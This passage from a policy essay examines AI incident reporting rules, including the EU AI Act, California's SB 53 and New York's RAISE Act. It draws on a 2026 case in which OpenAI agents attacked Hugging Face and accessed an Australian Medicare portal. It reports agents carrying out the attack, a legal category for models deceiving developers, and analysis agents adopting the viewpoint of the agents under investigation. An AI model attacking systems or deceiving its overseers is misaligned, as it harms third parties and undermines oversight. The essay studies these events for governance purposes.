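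The agreement could be more useful in cases like the espionage campaign. Suppose one group divides its work among the models of three developers. Each developer could summarise activity across its own accounts and still see only a third of the operation. An exchange would help if someone at one company became suspicious enough to share an account name or payment detail that the others had also recorded. But companies normally exchange information about threats they have recognised. If all three parts looked harmless, no developer would have a threat to report, and sharing every ordinary customer record would create the confidentiality problems that Dong's logic describes.

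### Companies and governments

OpenAI learned in August 2026 of the access to the Australian Medicare portal, which belongs to the country's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. An aggregator would not have shortened this delay, because OpenAI, like Ann, the sick neighbour's daughter, already had the information and only had to pass it on. OpenAI had been prompt with Hugging Face, informing the company on the day it made the connection and the public a day later.

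Several laws set deadlines, the obvious remedy for this kind of delay. The European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in education or the courts, and the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027.

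| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms |
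| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents at large developers | 72 hours |

A 72-hour limit would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare access sooner, if the access counted as an incident under the law. A 15-day limit might not have, since OpenAI may not have learned of the access until the end of August.

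Deadlines help much less when nobody has combined the information. Under all these rules, the time limit starts when the company learns of the incident, or of its own model's part in it. If the code's five-day limit applied to the Hugging Face attack, it would have started on about 20 July, nine days after the attack began. If a company never combines its records, the time limit never starts. Closing this gap would require another rule that makes companies combine certain records.

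The thresholds exclude most of the early evidence as well. The message board of May and June had killed nobody and disrupted no infrastructure. Even the attack fits California's law poorly. No one was hurt, so only the category for deceiving the developer could apply. The law counts such deception only if it occurs outside evaluations designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Governments will therefore tend to receive reports of completed harms rather than the minor observations that might have predicted them. They could lower the thresholds, but they would then need people or programs able to read many harmless reports.

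The AI Act divides duties among the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on that model, and the deployer who uses the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents widen the existing gaps in what these parties know about each other's work, and that duties that rely on providers disclosing information do not solve the problem of responsibility scattered over "many hands". A strong version of this argument would be that no single actor has the information the Act presumes somebody has.

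The Hugging Face incident is a counterexample to the strong version because it shows that having the information in one place isn't enough. OpenAI had trained the models, built the system that ran them as agents, and put the agents to work. It had the instructions, the transcripts and the messages. Hugging Face knew more about the damage to its own systems, but OpenAI had all the information needed to recognise and stop the agents.

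The claim is more plausible when different companies fill the three roles. For example, a bank might use an agent that a software firm built on a developer's model. The developer knows how the model behaved in tests, the software firm knows which tools the agent can use, and the bank knows which payments its customers asked for. If the agent starts sending money to the wrong accounts, the bank may notice first, but it may need the other two to help establish whether the cause is the model, the tools or the instructions. The three companies could agree by contract to share their records. That contract would not cover a stranger's agent on the open internet, where Reid and colleagues identify some risks that no existing actor is responsible for.

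The Act's scope is a further difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it applies to providers that place models or systems on the EU market, and to models and systems whose outputs are used in the EU. The model that carried out most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it is doubtful how far the Act's duties would have applied to it. A regulator that depends on these duties could know much less about the experiments behind a company's products than about the products themselves.

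Outside researchers can fill part of this gap. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. Combining incidents from several companies could reveal that their agents misbehave in the same way, which no company could learn from its own log, but METR cannot compel anyone to contribute.

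The investigation at OpenAI illustrates what such an aggregator would face. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, though they said they had noted any important removals. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

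Wijk and colleagues did not have time to read all this material, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The analysis agents made errors that took some time to find, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. Although the records were now in one place, the people responsible for combining them still had to rely on a summary by the kind of system they were investigating.
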